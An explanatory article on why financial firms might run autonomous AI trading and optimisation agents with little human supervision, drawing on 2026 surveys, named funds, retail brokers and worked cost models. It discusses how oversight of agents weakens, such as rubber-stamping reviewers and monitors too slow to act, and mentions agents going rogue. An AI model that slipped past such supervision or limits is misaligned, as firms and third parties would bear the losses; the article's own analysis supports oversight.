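# Financial incentives for running autonomous AI trading and optimisation systems with little human supervision

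## What limited human supervision means, and why firms might choose it

Stock exchanges began to computerise the flow of orders in the early 1970s, and software now chooses many of the orders as well as transmitting them. An autonomous system is software that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, such as trading profit, without a person approving each one. Banks, trading firms and fund managers can use such systems to buy and sell securities, set prices and move cash. Supervision is the human work of approving actions, monitoring systems, setting limits and stopping a system that goes wrong. This work takes time and money, so firms have a reason to cut it. But it also prevents losses, including some that would fall on people outside the firm, who have no say in how much supervision the firm pays for.

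### One trade, start to finish

Suppose a hypothetical fund has $500 million to invest. Its researchers have found that when card-payment data show a jump in spending at a retailer, the retailer's share price tends to rise over the next two days. The jump is a signal, meaning information that predicts a price change and loses value as others act on it. Based on today's data, the fund expects a rise of 0.3%, or 30 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of one per cent).

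In research, a person may decide which data to buy, which ideas to test and whether a pattern makes economic sense. A machine may only run a test that the researcher wrote, or it may propose the idea, write the code, test it on past prices and put it to use. If a program draws up a list of ten signals and a researcher picks one, most of the selection was automated, even though a person made the final choice.

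Next the fund chooses its position, meaning how much of the share to hold. A common method weighs expected gain against risk. Let x be the sum invested, μ the expected return and σ² the variance of that return, which measures how widely it could swing. The program picks the x that makes

μx − ½λσ²x²

as large as possible, which gives x = μ/(λσ²). The number λ stands for the firm's dislike of risk, and doubling it halves the position. Under a strict arrangement a portfolio manager looks at the program's answer, say $4 million, and accepts or changes it. Under a looser one the manager sets λ once a quarter and the program sizes every position from then on, so that one human decision governs thousands of trades. A firm could also let the machine choose λ, or swap the formula for another.

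The fund then has to execute the trade. At $50 a share, $4 million buys 80,000 shares. A single order of that size would push the price up, so an execution algorithm might split it into 160 orders of 500 shares and spread them over the day. The signal is worth $12,000 if the forecast is right, but the fund loses about $8,000 of that if buying pushes the price up by 10 basis points and selling later pushes it down by as much. A person may choose the algorithm, the deadline and the highest acceptable price, and let the algorithm set the timing, size and venue of each small order. Few firms would want a trader to approve 160 orders by hand, and every delay reduces the signal's value.

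To control risk, software may check each order against limits before sending it, such as no more than 2% of the fund in one company ($10 million here), a maximum order size, or no more buying after a certain loss for the day. People can set the limits, but in fast trading only a machine can apply them to each order in time. When a system hits a limit, someone has to make the harder judgement of whether the loss is bad luck or a broken model, and whether to raise the limit or use the kill switch, a control that stops a system's activity at once. Limits enforced by separate software, which the trading system cannot change, hold even if the system fails to follow limits written into its own instructions.

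"The trading decision" therefore covers several steps, and a firm can automate some without the others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The 30 basis points are a prediction. "Buy 80,000 shares" is a recommendation, which becomes a decision when a person or program with the authority to do so commits the fund's money.

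### Four kinds of system

The oldest kind is the fixed-rule algorithm. Programmers specify what it should do in each situation, such as buying 100 shares if the price falls 1% below its 20-day average and selling them when the price returns to that average. A statistical learning model estimates its rule from data instead. People choose what it should predict, which data it learns from and the general form of the model. A fitting procedure then sets the model's parameters, which may number in the millions. The model usually produces a forecast, which a person or another program still has to turn into a trade.

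Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a numerical reward such as trading profit. The system observes a situation (prices, current holdings, time left in the day), takes an action, and receives a reward. Over time, it becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned higher rewards. It learns directly what to do, so it does not need to produce a forecast. Its designers choose the reward and the permitted actions, but they may not know what strategy training will produce.

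An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans, uses tools and acts over many steps. An agent told to earn a steady return from European shares might decide to read company filings, write a program to test an idea, then drop the idea and buy something else. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a loop in which such agents take in market information, store experience, reason, trade and learn from the outcome, whereas conventional quantitative models predict prices or returns. Only 80 of the 185 works it includes both produce tradable actions (orders, position changes or allocations) and test them in a historical, simulated or live market. Another survey, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), lists continuous learning among the defining traits of agents, though this can mean only that the agent keeps notes on past trades while the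 underlying language model stays the same.

Firms can combine the four kinds. For example, an agent may get a forecast from a statistical model and send its order to a fixed-rule execution algorithm.

A trading system's autonomy depends on how much of the decision people leave to it, not on how fast it trades. Suppose one firm runs a rule that offers to buy a share one cent below the middle of the market and to sell it one cent above, shifting both prices as its holdings grow. The rule updates a thousand times a second, too fast for anyone to approve each quote. But people made the important choices beforehand, and anyone with the rule and its inputs can work out the next quote. A second firm runs a more autonomous system, an agent that trades only twice a week but picks its own strategy. The firm has hours to review each trade, but on Monday it cannot tell whether the agent will hold bank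 shares or wheat futures on Friday.

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, makes a similar distinction, separating algorithmic, machine-learning and agentic finance more by how much of the decision process each automates than by how sophisticated the model is. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, defines an autonomous financial agent more strictly. The agent must use a language model, hold assets or payment credentials, plan and execute transactions without approval for each one, and interact with outside systems such as exchanges. This definition excludes fixed-rule trading bots of any speed, tools that wait for a person's confirmation, and chatbots that can only advise.

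A fixed rule can still be unsafe. A mistake in it can repeat thousands of times before anyone notices, and its developers may not foresee how it will interact with other firms' algorithms. But a reviewer can supervise it by reading it before it runs. Reading an agent's code and instructions reveals much less about the trades it will make, so more of the supervision has to happen while the agent is running.

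### What optimisation systems cover

An optimisation system searches for the actions or settings that make some number as large or as small as possible. In order execution, for example, a program that spreads an 80,000-share trade over a day balances the cost of trading quickly against the risk that the price moves unfavourably in the meantime. In pricing, a market maker (a firm that stands ready both to buy and to sell) has to set two prices and keep adjusting them, and a lender has to find a rate that wins customers without losing money on them. In cash management, a bank or company decides how much money to keep in each account and currency, since idle cash earns little and a missed payment is expensive.

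Firms also use optimisation systems to produce other systems, by searching for better models or trading strategies. A program generates a trading formula, tests it on past prices, keeps or alters it, and starts again. Xia and colleagues count this automated discovery of signals among the main functions of trading agents, along with portfolio choice and risk control. Research organisations outside finance can run similar loops to improve AI models.

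A program's search for strategies is hard to supervise because the reviewer may see only the best result. If the program tests 1,000 worthless strategies and each has a 5% chance of looking good by luck, about 50 will look good. A reviewer who sees one of those 50 without knowing how many others failed has little basis for judging it.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it takes effect. The fund's agent proposes buying the retailer's shares, but no order goes out until the portfolio manager has read its reasons and approved. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The execution algorithm sends its 160 orders while a trader follows them on a screen with a pause button. The algorithm keeps buying if the trader steps away, whereas the fund's agent can't buy anything while the portfolio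 manager is away.

When the human is out of the loop, people set the system's goals and limits beforehand and review its results afterwards. For example, a system might trade currencies overnight within a fixed loss limit, and its owners would read the results in the morning.

Monitoring helps only if the person watching can act in time. If a system sends 100 orders a second and a trader needs 30 seconds to notice a fault and press the stop button, the trader is on the loop only in name for that kind of fault, because the system will already have sent 3,000 orders.

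Regulators use similar terms. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its June 2026 draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop among common forms of oversight. The draft's closest term to "out of the loop" is "human-in-command", in which people decide how much autonomy a system gets, set its guardrails and manage its overall effect. This form is meant for highly autonomous systems such as AI agents. Both terms can describe the same trading desk, but "in command" implies that somebody continues to manage the system, which "out of the loop" leaves open.

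A firm can also mix the positions. In its final text of October 2026, the FSB asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. For example, an agent might trade freely up to $1 million and need a person's approval above that. The unit of approval also matters, because "a person approves every trade" may refer to a $4 million purchase as a whole or to each of the 160 small orders inside it.

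Approval is only one part of supervision, and a firm that stops requiring it may add to the other parts. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes meetings with regulated firms at which participants said that AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails. A firm that drops approval but pays five people to test and monitor its agent may well supervise it more than a firm whose manager clicks through 300 proposals a day.

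### The argument that firms will supervise too little

The case for expecting too little supervision rests on five premises.

1. Removing human approval raises profit in some activities. Signals lose value while they wait for approval, and approvers draw salaries.
2. Rivals who remove it press others to follow, because they can reach a signal first, quote better prices or charge lower fees.
3. Outsiders cannot see how much supervision a firm does, so they cannot reward it. To a client who compares returns and fees, a careful fund looks like a careless one until something breaks.
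4. The firm does not bear the whole loss from a failure. Part of it is an external loss, meaning harm that falls on others and that the firm does not pay for.
5. The supervision that firms keep weakens. A manager who has approved 500 sound proposals is likely to read the next one less closely.

If these hold, firms will supervise less than would be best for everyone. The best amount is the point at which one more hour of supervision costs as much as the losses it prevents across everyone affected. That can be far less than having a person approve every trade, and for some systems it may be very little.

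Suppose, using invented figures, that human approval costs a firm $3 million a year in salaries and missed trades, and that removing it raises the yearly chance of a serious failure from 1% to 2%. A failure would destroy $1 billion, of which the firm would bear $200 million. Removing approval saves the firm $3 million a year and adds only $2 million to its expected losses, so the firm removes it. But the expected loss to society as a whole, including the firm, rises by $10 million a year. More generally, let g be the yearly saving, Δp the added chance of failure, L the total loss and b the share that the firm bears. The firm gains from removing approval when g > bΔpL, but society gains only when g > ΔpL. If g falls between these two values, the firm gains while society loses, which can't happen if b equals 1. Even this overstates the benefit to society, because it counts all of g as a gain,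 when some of the profit from trading faster is money that slower traders lose.

Premises 1 and 4 alone produce this gap, even in a firm with no rivals. Competition widens it by raising g, because once rivals have dropped approval, a firm that keeps it loses clients as well as trades and money spent on salaries. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the FSB's final text lists reduced competitiveness as a risk of not adopting AI. But premise 2 requires more than pressure to adopt AI. A firm can buy the same agent as its rival and still have a person approve its actions, so the premise holds only if the firm loses business by keeping that person.

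Premise 3 rules out one way a careful firm might recover its $3 million. If clients, lenders and insurers could observe supervision, they could reward it with larger investments, cheaper loans or lower premiums. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025) includes information asymmetries, where one side of a bargain knows more than the other, among the market failures it associates with AI's systemic risks. This does not establish that supervision in particular is hard to observe, since an auditor or a regulator might be able to inspect a firm on its clients' behalf.

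The fifth premise can support either side of the argument. The FSB draft says effective oversight requires people with the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and it tells firms to investigate reviewers who always approve what an agent recommends. Where reviewers approve recommendations without scrutiny, the firm's risk is closer to 2% than to the 1% it believes it has paid for. But removing that approval step would then do little further harm, and a rule forcing firms to keep it would add little safety.

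Gong, however, thinks the most plausible near-term outcome is "bounded autonomy", in which agents work as supervised co-pilots, monitoring systems and constrained execution tools inside human decision processes. Firms seem to be near that position now, since only 2% of respondents to a 2026 UK survey reported agents with broad autonomy, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

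## How much autonomy financial firms grant in 2026

The 2% figure comes from the fourth survey of AI in UK finance by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Bank published the results on 26 October 2026 in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*. The regulators asked whether firms use AI and, more directly relevant to supervision, how much firms let their AI agents do alone.

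### What UK firms told their regulators

Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% reported using AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed after 2024, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes, so the comparison is rough. Only 118 firms took part in 2024, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The 2026 figures on agents are based on the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire. These firms described their own practice and do not represent the whole sector.

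Of the 105 firms, 80% had already deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year, Lewis Silkin reports. Most of the agents recommend an action and leave a person to decide and carry it out. About two firms (2%) had broadly autonomous agents. Fewer than 10% (ten firms at most) expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments. Firms were much more willing to use agents for coding, internal productivity and messages to customers. A bank can therefore be among the 80% because its programmers use a coding agent, even if its trading desk uses no agents.

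There may still be more automation in these firms than the 2% suggests. The figure covers only AI agents, so a bank whose execution algorithm sends thousands of orders a day without approval could truthfully report that no agent executes its trades. It is also a share of firms, not of trades or money. The top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of the "high-materiality" ones (roughly, those whose failure would do most harm), so the two firms that make up the 2% could account for much or little of the reported AI use, depending on which firms they are. Some respondents may hardly trade, so the under-10% figure is a poor guide to trading firms. The firms were also answering their own regulators, which gave them a reason to describe their agents cautiously.

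A person who approves an agent's recommendations is a weaker check if the firm did not build the system and does not understand it well. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the reported AI systems and 53% of the high-materiality ones. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported a share of one third, though of "use cases" rather than systems. For systems they had built, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, but only 24% did so for systems they had bought. For high-materiality systems from outside, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contract terms. If a bought-in agent recommends selling bank shares, the portfolio manager can check its stated reasons against the market. But if the supplier changed the underlying model last week, she may not know that the agent now weighs those reasons differently.

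Firms also rely on few suppliers. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of reported provider relationships, and the three largest sellers of access to AI models for 54%. Firms classed many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving. A firm in that position may hesitate to switch off a faulty system because its work would stop too.

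Firms reported stronger controls before deployment than after it. Human approval, pre-deployment review and supplier checks were common, but ongoing monitoring and periodic review were much less common. This emphasis suits fixed rules better than agents, which need more of their supervision while running.

### Why other surveys give different figures

Three other surveys from 2026 asked financial firms about AI agents. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, published *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* in April. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, released another in June, and CIO Dive reported the survey's main figures. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission surveyed firms in July and August, and HK01 reported the results in *代理型AI席捲金融業*.

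| Survey | Who answered | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA | 105 UK firms | Firms with agents deployed | 80% |
| | | Firms with broadly autonomous agents | 2% |
| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance | 352 financial firms worldwide | Firms piloting or using agentic AI | 52% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, from CIO Dive | Financial services firms | Firms with agents deployed | 62% |
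| | | Of those, firms that give agents autonomy | 93% |
| Securities and Futures Commission, from HK01 | 20 large groups and their 78 licensed Hong Kong affiliates | Firms using agentic AI in operations | 30% |
| | | Firms piloting it | 25% |

The Cambridge figure of 52% includes 29% of firms that were only running pilots. That leaves 23% that had gone further, far below the UK's 80%. The mix of firms makes the gap harder to explain, because 203 of the 352 were fintechs (younger, technology-based companies), and fintechs were ahead of traditional institutions by 57% to 45%. Timing probably accounts for some of the gap, since the Cambridge results came out six months earlier. Firm size may account for more, since over half of the Cambridge firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, whereas the largest firms in the UK survey were moving fastest. The surveys' terms could matter too, because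 a firm with one coding assistant might well report that it has deployed an AI agent but not consider itself an adopter of "agentic AI".

The Cloud Security Alliance's figures look much harder to reconcile with the UK's. If 93% of the 62% give their agents autonomy, that is 58% of all firms surveyed, or 29 times the UK figure for broad autonomy. The word "broad" could account for most of the difference. An agent that resets a password at an employee's request has some autonomy, because nobody approves the reset. A firm running it could correctly say that it gives its agents autonomy but not broad autonomy. CIO Dive's article neither defines autonomy nor describes the sample, so the 93% is weak evidence about trading or payments.

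A smaller share of firms used agentic AI in Hong Kong than in the UK, although the Hong Kong survey covered large groups. Firms there used it to find data, draft documents and write software, and for "some trading-related activities", which could mean anything from summarising news for a trader to placing an order. The degree of human involvement varied across these uses.

The share of firms that have agents ranges from 30% to 80%, depending on the survey and its methods, and is a poor guide to how much supervision those agents get. The UK's under-10% figure for trades, payments and customer outcomes is more relevant, and it is evidence against the idea that competition has already driven people out of these decisions. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, took a compatible view on 1 April. CNA's *Bank of England says it is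 testing AI risks to financial system* reports that the committee found firms had not yet deployed agentic tools in ways that pose systemic risk, but warned that the risk could rise quickly.

### Who approves trades at named firms

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the hedge fund managers Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026 cited in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Citadel, Bridgewater and their rival Man Group are nonetheless expanding their use of AI in research and operations while warning against overreliance on it, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*.

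A firm can ban AI from deciding trades and still not have a person pick each one. Quantitative firms such as D.E. Shaw have tried for decades to take human whims out of trading, according to *Hedge Fund Launched By Instacart Co-Founder Has AI Call Shots*, a Bloomberg report in News India Times. At such firms, people may approve a model once and then let it trade for months. The large firms' ban seems to apply to newer systems, whose next trade nobody can predict.

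Traders do not expect agents to replace them soon. They cite the risk of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Traders have an obvious interest in this answer, though that does not make it wrong. Participants at Bank of England roundtables in late 2025 said that risk functions are also cautious, which may delay the deployment of AI. They attributed this caution to a shortage of AI skills and a wish to show regulators full compliance, and disagreed about whether so much caution was good.

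Small new hedge funds have less of this machinery and tend to describe themselves as run by AI, but many still have a person make the final decision. Hedgeweek's *AI powered hedge fund startups seek edge over industry giants*, drawing on Bloomberg, describes new firms that build their research around large numbers of AI agents but leave investment decisions to human portfolio managers.

Poesis, a ten-person asset manager in California, uses AI agents to run research, propose trades and help with timing for its AI Clarity strategy, which holds 80 to 100 large American companies for about three years each. Co-founder Alex Popa and the investment team set the risk limits and approve every trade before execution, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Goldman Sachs and Capital Group Veterans Will Open Poesis’s AI-Run Equity Strategy* (2026). Approval is a small burden for a fund like this because it trades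 rarely and a day's delay hardly matters to a three-year forecast. If it holds 100 companies for three years each, it replaces about 33 a year, which means about 66 purchases and sales, or little more than one a week. Adjusting position sizes, and a hedge that bets against share indices in bad markets, would add some more.

In a one-week experiment, Poesis let teams of agents run two strategies with full autonomy, one a long-term approach in the style of Warren Buffett and the other a fast strategy designed to be neutral to market movements. Both stayed within their mandates, The Insider reports, citing Bloomberg. A week is too short to learn much about rare failures, or about any aspect of a strategy that holds shares for years.

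Poesis plans to take outside money in early 2027, and HedgeCo.Net presents human approval as Poesis's answer to investors who worry about agents making decisions. This is a small piece of evidence against the premise that firms cannot earn anything from supervision, because Poesis is using it to attract clients. Investors can ask whether a person approves each trade, but will find it harder to learn how carefully that person reads the proposals.

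Bracket22 shows how much labour a firm can cut while a human still approves its decisions. Its founder, Brian Kelly, used to run a cryptocurrency hedge fund with seven or eight employees. He now trades cryptocurrencies, shares and commodities with a set of specialised agents, one for technical analysis, one for quantitative strategies and one to pull the work together. Hedgeweek's *Bracket22’s AI-only hedge fund model cuts costs* reports that, by Kelly's own estimate, yearly labour-related costs fell from $5 million to as little as $40,000. Unlike the old fund, Bracket22 invests only his own capital, so some of the saving may have nothing to do with AI. Despite the "AI-only" label, Kelly told CNBC that he uses his own judgement to make the final decision. Nearly all of the saving came from replacing people who did research and other work, and he would save very little more by removing himself.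 But the quality of his approval may suffer. Kelly reckons that he is at least ten times more productive, and if that means ten times as many proposals, he can give each one only a tenth of the attention he could before.

Minotaur Capital, in Sydney, has no human analysts. Its system reads nearly 5,000 news articles a day, according to Claw Times. But a fund can automate all of its research and still have a person approve the trades, as Kelly does, so reports that a fund has replaced its analysts are poor evidence that it has dropped supervision.

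The clearest exception is Abundance, a Palo Alto hedge fund started by Apoorva Mehta, a co-founder of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Thousands of its AI agents look for ideas, choose shares to bet on or against, set the size of the bets and execute trades. Mehta said in the Bloomberg report that AI alone runs some of the firm's stock-picking strategies, and that others in preparation will have some human involvement for now. The aim is for AI to run the whole fund. Ten people work at the firm, building and maintaining the models, so humans may still supervise the AI in other ways even where they don't approve its trades.

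Another firm, Lumenai Investments, announced a fund in its April press release *Lumenai to Launch First Fully Agentic AI Hedge Fund* (2026) that would let agents make decisions and confine people to governance, risk supervision and strategy. The fund was due to start in June and had no operating history, so the release is evidence of what Lumenai thought would appeal to investors more than of how anybody trades.

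Abundance, the most autonomous fund of the group, trades mostly its own capital. That may be why it grants so much autonomy, since a founder who risks his own money does not have to persuade clients that an unsupervised agent is safe. But Poesis and Bracket22 have also been trading their founders' money, and both kept a person approving trades.

### Retail brokers and their customers' agents

Individual investors can already give AI more autonomy than most of these professionals do. Robinhood, Webull and several other brokers let customers connect an agent such as Claude or Codex to a brokerage account and have it trade by itself, according to a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Colin Edsman, a hairstylist and stay-at-home father, runs three Claude agents. One scans the market for promising shares and funds, another checks his open positions before each day's close, and the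 third writes a weekly performance report. A bank would count the last two jobs as supervision, so Edsman has automated part of the supervision as well as the trading.

Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old customer of the broker Public, has a Codex agent that searches data on options (contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price) for large, aggressive trades that probably come from institutions. The agent scores these trades, checks the best against a list of criteria, and then buys. Ahrens has chosen to leave the trading to the agent, and likes being able to make money "without having to lift a finger".

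Brokers do impose some limits. Robinhood keeps the agent's portfolio in a separate account and notifies the customer of every trade. The separate account caps the loss at the amount the customer deposited, provided that the agent cannot borrow or take on obligations larger than the balance. The notifications put the customer on the loop only if he reads them in time to act, which a hairdresser in the middle of an appointment might not do.

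Neil McDonald, the US chief executive of Moomoo, which introduced agentic trading in April 2026, estimates that agents could execute about 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of the year. He has a product to promote, and his forecast covers only Moomoo's volume. A small share of customers could produce that result. If 2% of customers used agents and each traded twelve times as much as an ordinary customer, agents would account for about 20% of volume.

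Even so, 20% would be far higher than the UK survey's 2%, though both could be accurate. The survey asked firms about the agents they deploy. It would not count customers' agents, even at a broker that uses no autonomous agents of its own but carries thousands of trades from its customers' agents. Customers' use of such agents may grow. Sheldon Mills, who led the FCA's *The Mills Review*, a 2026 study of AI in retail finance, expects consumers to soon have agents that act for them.

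### Why a hairdresser's account may have less supervision than a bank's desk

Edsman's agents have more autonomy than Goldman Sachs's, even though Goldman can spend much more on testing and monitoring. This is partly because supervision costs much more per dollar on a small account. If an agent makes ten trades a week and its owner spends five minutes checking each, the checks take about 43 hours a year. At $25 an hour, they cost about $1,080, or 13.5% of an $8,000 account, which is more than most strategies are likely to earn. A $500 million fund that pays a full-time reviewer $200,000 a year spends 0.04% of its assets.

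There are also fewer people who can object to Edsman using an agent. At a bank, a trader who wants to use one needs approval from a risk function that reports to someone else, and the bank answers to clients and regulators. Edsman is the owner, trader and risk manager, so he needs nobody's permission. The broker could insist on more supervision, but a broker that earns money on each trade gains from the extra volume, while the customer bears the losses.

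This does not necessarily mean that the hairdresser supervises too little. An investor who risks only his own savings bears almost all of the loss from a failure, so the amount of supervision he chooses is close to what would be best for everyone. A bank whose trading goes badly wrong can hurt its lenders and the firms it trades with, and may bear a much smaller share of the loss. On these grounds, a bank should supervise its trading systems more closely than an individual investing his own savings.

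The reasoning fails if investors misjudge the risk, and some evidence suggests that many would. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), four in five less-experienced UK investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest, yet only 40% of consumers recognise that they have no recourse after acting on advice from general-purpose AI tools. Investors who expect compensation for a bad trade underestimate what they could lose, so they will check the agent less.

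It also fails if many small accounts move together. Irene Aldridge, a former quantitative trader who studies AI in markets, told the Wall Street Journal that agents searching the same public data could crowd into similar positions and make prices more volatile. One hairdresser's agent selling $8,000 of shares affects nobody else, but if 100,000 such agents sell the same shares in the same hour, they sell $800 million, and some of the resulting loss falls on people who never used an agent.

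## What a firm gains by removing human approval

Convenience may be enough reason for an individual investor to let an agent trade, but a firm that already pays people to approve trades needs a stronger reason to stop. Without human approval, it might trade sooner, act on more ideas or spend less on staff. Each gain is large for some firms and negligible for others, and a firm can often get most of it while a person still approves the trades.

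### What a five-minute delay costs

Suppose a signal is worth V basis points to a firm that trades on it at once, and that this value halves every h minutes. If a person takes d minutes to approve the trade, and trading costs c basis points, the firm earns

V × 2^(−d/h) − c

Suppose a trading signal is worth 8 basis points, has a half-life of 10 minutes, and costs 4 basis points to trade. A firm that acts at once nets 4 basis points. If approval takes 5 minutes, the signal is worth about 5.7 when the order goes out and the firm nets 1.7. If approval takes 10 minutes, the firm nets nothing. The 5-minute delay reduces the signal's value by 29% but the firm's profit by nearly 60%, because trading costs stay the same.

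With a half-life of 30 days, the same five minutes costs less than a thousandth of a basis point. Even a whole day's delay would cost under 0.2 basis points, or about 5% of the profit. Other half-lives give these results for a five-minute delay:

| Half-life of the signal | Value left (basis points) | Profit after costs | Share of profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.25 | None: the trade would lose money | 100% |
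| 10 minutes | 5.66 | 1.66 | 59% |
| 1 hour | 7.55 | 3.55 | 11% |
| 1 day | 7.98 | 3.98 | 0.5% |
| 30 days | 8.00 | 4.00 | 0.02% |

On a $4 million position, the approval delay costs about $940 if the half-life is 10 minutes and 26 cents if it is 30 days. If the approver earns $200,000 for a 2,000-hour year, her time adds about $8 in both cases.

The $940 is a little too high, because a firm that expects a delay can place a smaller order. Much of the cost of a large trade is the price impact of the firm's own buying. If impact rises in proportion to the order size Q, at a rate k, the firm earns Q(V − kQ). Profit is largest, at V²/4k, when Q = V/2k and impact equals half of the signal's value V. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (2023) includes the same result. A five-minute delay lowers V by 29% and V² by half. So if all trading costs are price impact, the firm can cut its order from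 $4 million to $2.8 million and lose 50% of its profit instead of 59%.

According to *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact*, the quicker a signal fades, the faster a firm has to trade and the more price impact it has to accept. These higher trading costs offset some of what the firm gains by skipping approval.

### Signals that last for days

*Generative AI for Stock Selection* (Rasekhschaffe, 2026) measured how quickly some AI-generated signals fade. A language model wrote code that turned data on prices, analysts' forecasts and options into signals, and a statistical model used those signals to forecast the returns of about 2,500 large American companies. The test covered 2019 to 2024 and measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return divided by the volatility of its returns.

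The AI's signals, combined with conventional ones, produced a Sharpe ratio of 1.65 when trades took place one day after the signal. The ratio was 1.56 after two days, 0.95 after five and 0.83 after ten. Since an extra day lowered it by only about 5%, a five-minute approval would have made hardly any difference. The decay was less regular than in the half-life model. The ratio fell quickly over the first five days and then levelled off, perhaps because the strategy combined signals that fade quickly with others that last.

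This strategy made money after costs by trading more slowly. At full speed it replaced nearly its whole portfolio every day, and trading costs reduced its Sharpe ratio from 2.27 to −1.24. Averaging the forecasts over 21 days cut trading by 82% and raised the ratio after costs to 0.78. *On the Effect of Alpha Decay and Transaction Costs* (Ma and Smith, 2025) shows mathematically how a firm that always takes the trade with the best immediate reward can do worse in the long run, because frequent trading steadily reduces its cash.

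Tests that leave out trading costs exaggerate the value of speed. Only 47 of the 80 trading systems in Xia and colleagues' core sample had reported tests that included explicit trading costs.

Approval may also be a small part of the delay. Pulkit Jaiswal, chief executive of AgentSmyth, which makes AI agents for financial firms, told the technology broadcaster theCUBE that its agents cut the time from idea to trade from hours to seconds, even though a person still has to approve. Jaiswal is selling a product, and nobody can check a trade carefully in a few seconds. But if research takes three hours and approval takes five minutes, using agents to cut the research to one minute lets the firm trade after six minutes instead of 185. The firm keeps its approver and still saves 97% of the time it would save by removing approval as well.

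Removing approval is most profitable when a signal fades within minutes and trading costs take much of its value. Market making and trading on price gaps between two exchanges both fit this description. Firms can run both with fixed rules that a person approves once, before trading starts. An AI agent with the same freedom adds something beyond fixed rules only if the opportunity disappears in minutes and the trade needs judgement that nobody could write down as a rule. Interpreting an unexpected central bank announcement might be an example.

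### Covering 200 stocks instead of 20

People also limit how many ideas a firm can pursue. Ang, Azimbayev and Kim write in *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026) that an analyst can cover only 10 to 20 companies in depth, and they consider the limited attention of human decision-makers the tightest constraint on large investors. Apoorva Mehta gave a similar reason for handing stock-picking at Abundance to agents, saying in the Bloomberg report carried by News India Times that people "can only track so many opportunities at once".

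The fundamental law of active management, which Richard Grinold published in 1989, is a formula for what extra ideas are worth:

information ratio = skill per bet × √(number of independent bets per year)

The information ratio is a fund's return above its benchmark divided by the volatility of that extra return. *Quant 4.0* (2023) defines skill as the correlation between the fund's forecasts and actual outcomes. For a given level of skill, the ratio rises with the square root of the number of independent bets, because gains and losses on those bets partly cancel out. If a fund makes 100 equal, independent bets instead of one, its expected gain is 100 times as large, but the volatility of its result is only 10 times as large. Polakow and Gebbie (2018), in *How many independent bets are there in an emerging market?*, give the example of an investor who is right 60% of the time. One bet gives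 an information ratio of 0.2, five give 0.45 and twenty give 0.90.

Divya Nettimi, who founded the hedge fund Avala Global, predicts that within three to five years an analyst who used to cover 20 stocks could cover 200 with a fleet of agents (Bloomberg, *Fleet of AI Bots Will Supercharge Hedge Fund Power, Nettimi Says*, 2026). By Grinold's formula, ten times as many bets would multiply the analyst's information ratio by √10, or about 3.2, provided that each bet is as skilful as before and independent of the others. A ratio of 0.5 would rise to 1.6.

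Correlation between the bets can remove most of this gain. If every pair of bets has a correlation of ρ, then N bets are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 20 bets count as 6.9 and 200 bets as 9.6. The information ratio then rises by 18% instead of more than tripling, and no number of further bets can bring the count above 10.

Skill per bet may fall as well. An analyst who knows 20 companies closely will probably know 200 less well, even with help. A fund can also make more bets by acting on weaker signals, but *Quant 4.0* warns that this lets in more false ones. To cancel the gain from covering 200 stocks instead of 20, skill has to fall by 68% if the bets are independent, but by only 15% if they have a correlation of 0.1.

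Polakow and Gebbie's data show how much correlation can reduce the number of independent bets. They estimated how many separate sources of variation lay behind the returns of 41 of the most heavily traded shares in Johannesburg. They found at most eight, since mining shares tended to move together and so did banks. Adding 8 South African government bonds and 13 international assets raised the number only to 13. South Africa's market is unusually concentrated, with a third of its value in five companies, so 41 American shares might contain more independent bets. A fund can also hedge out movements that its shares have in common.

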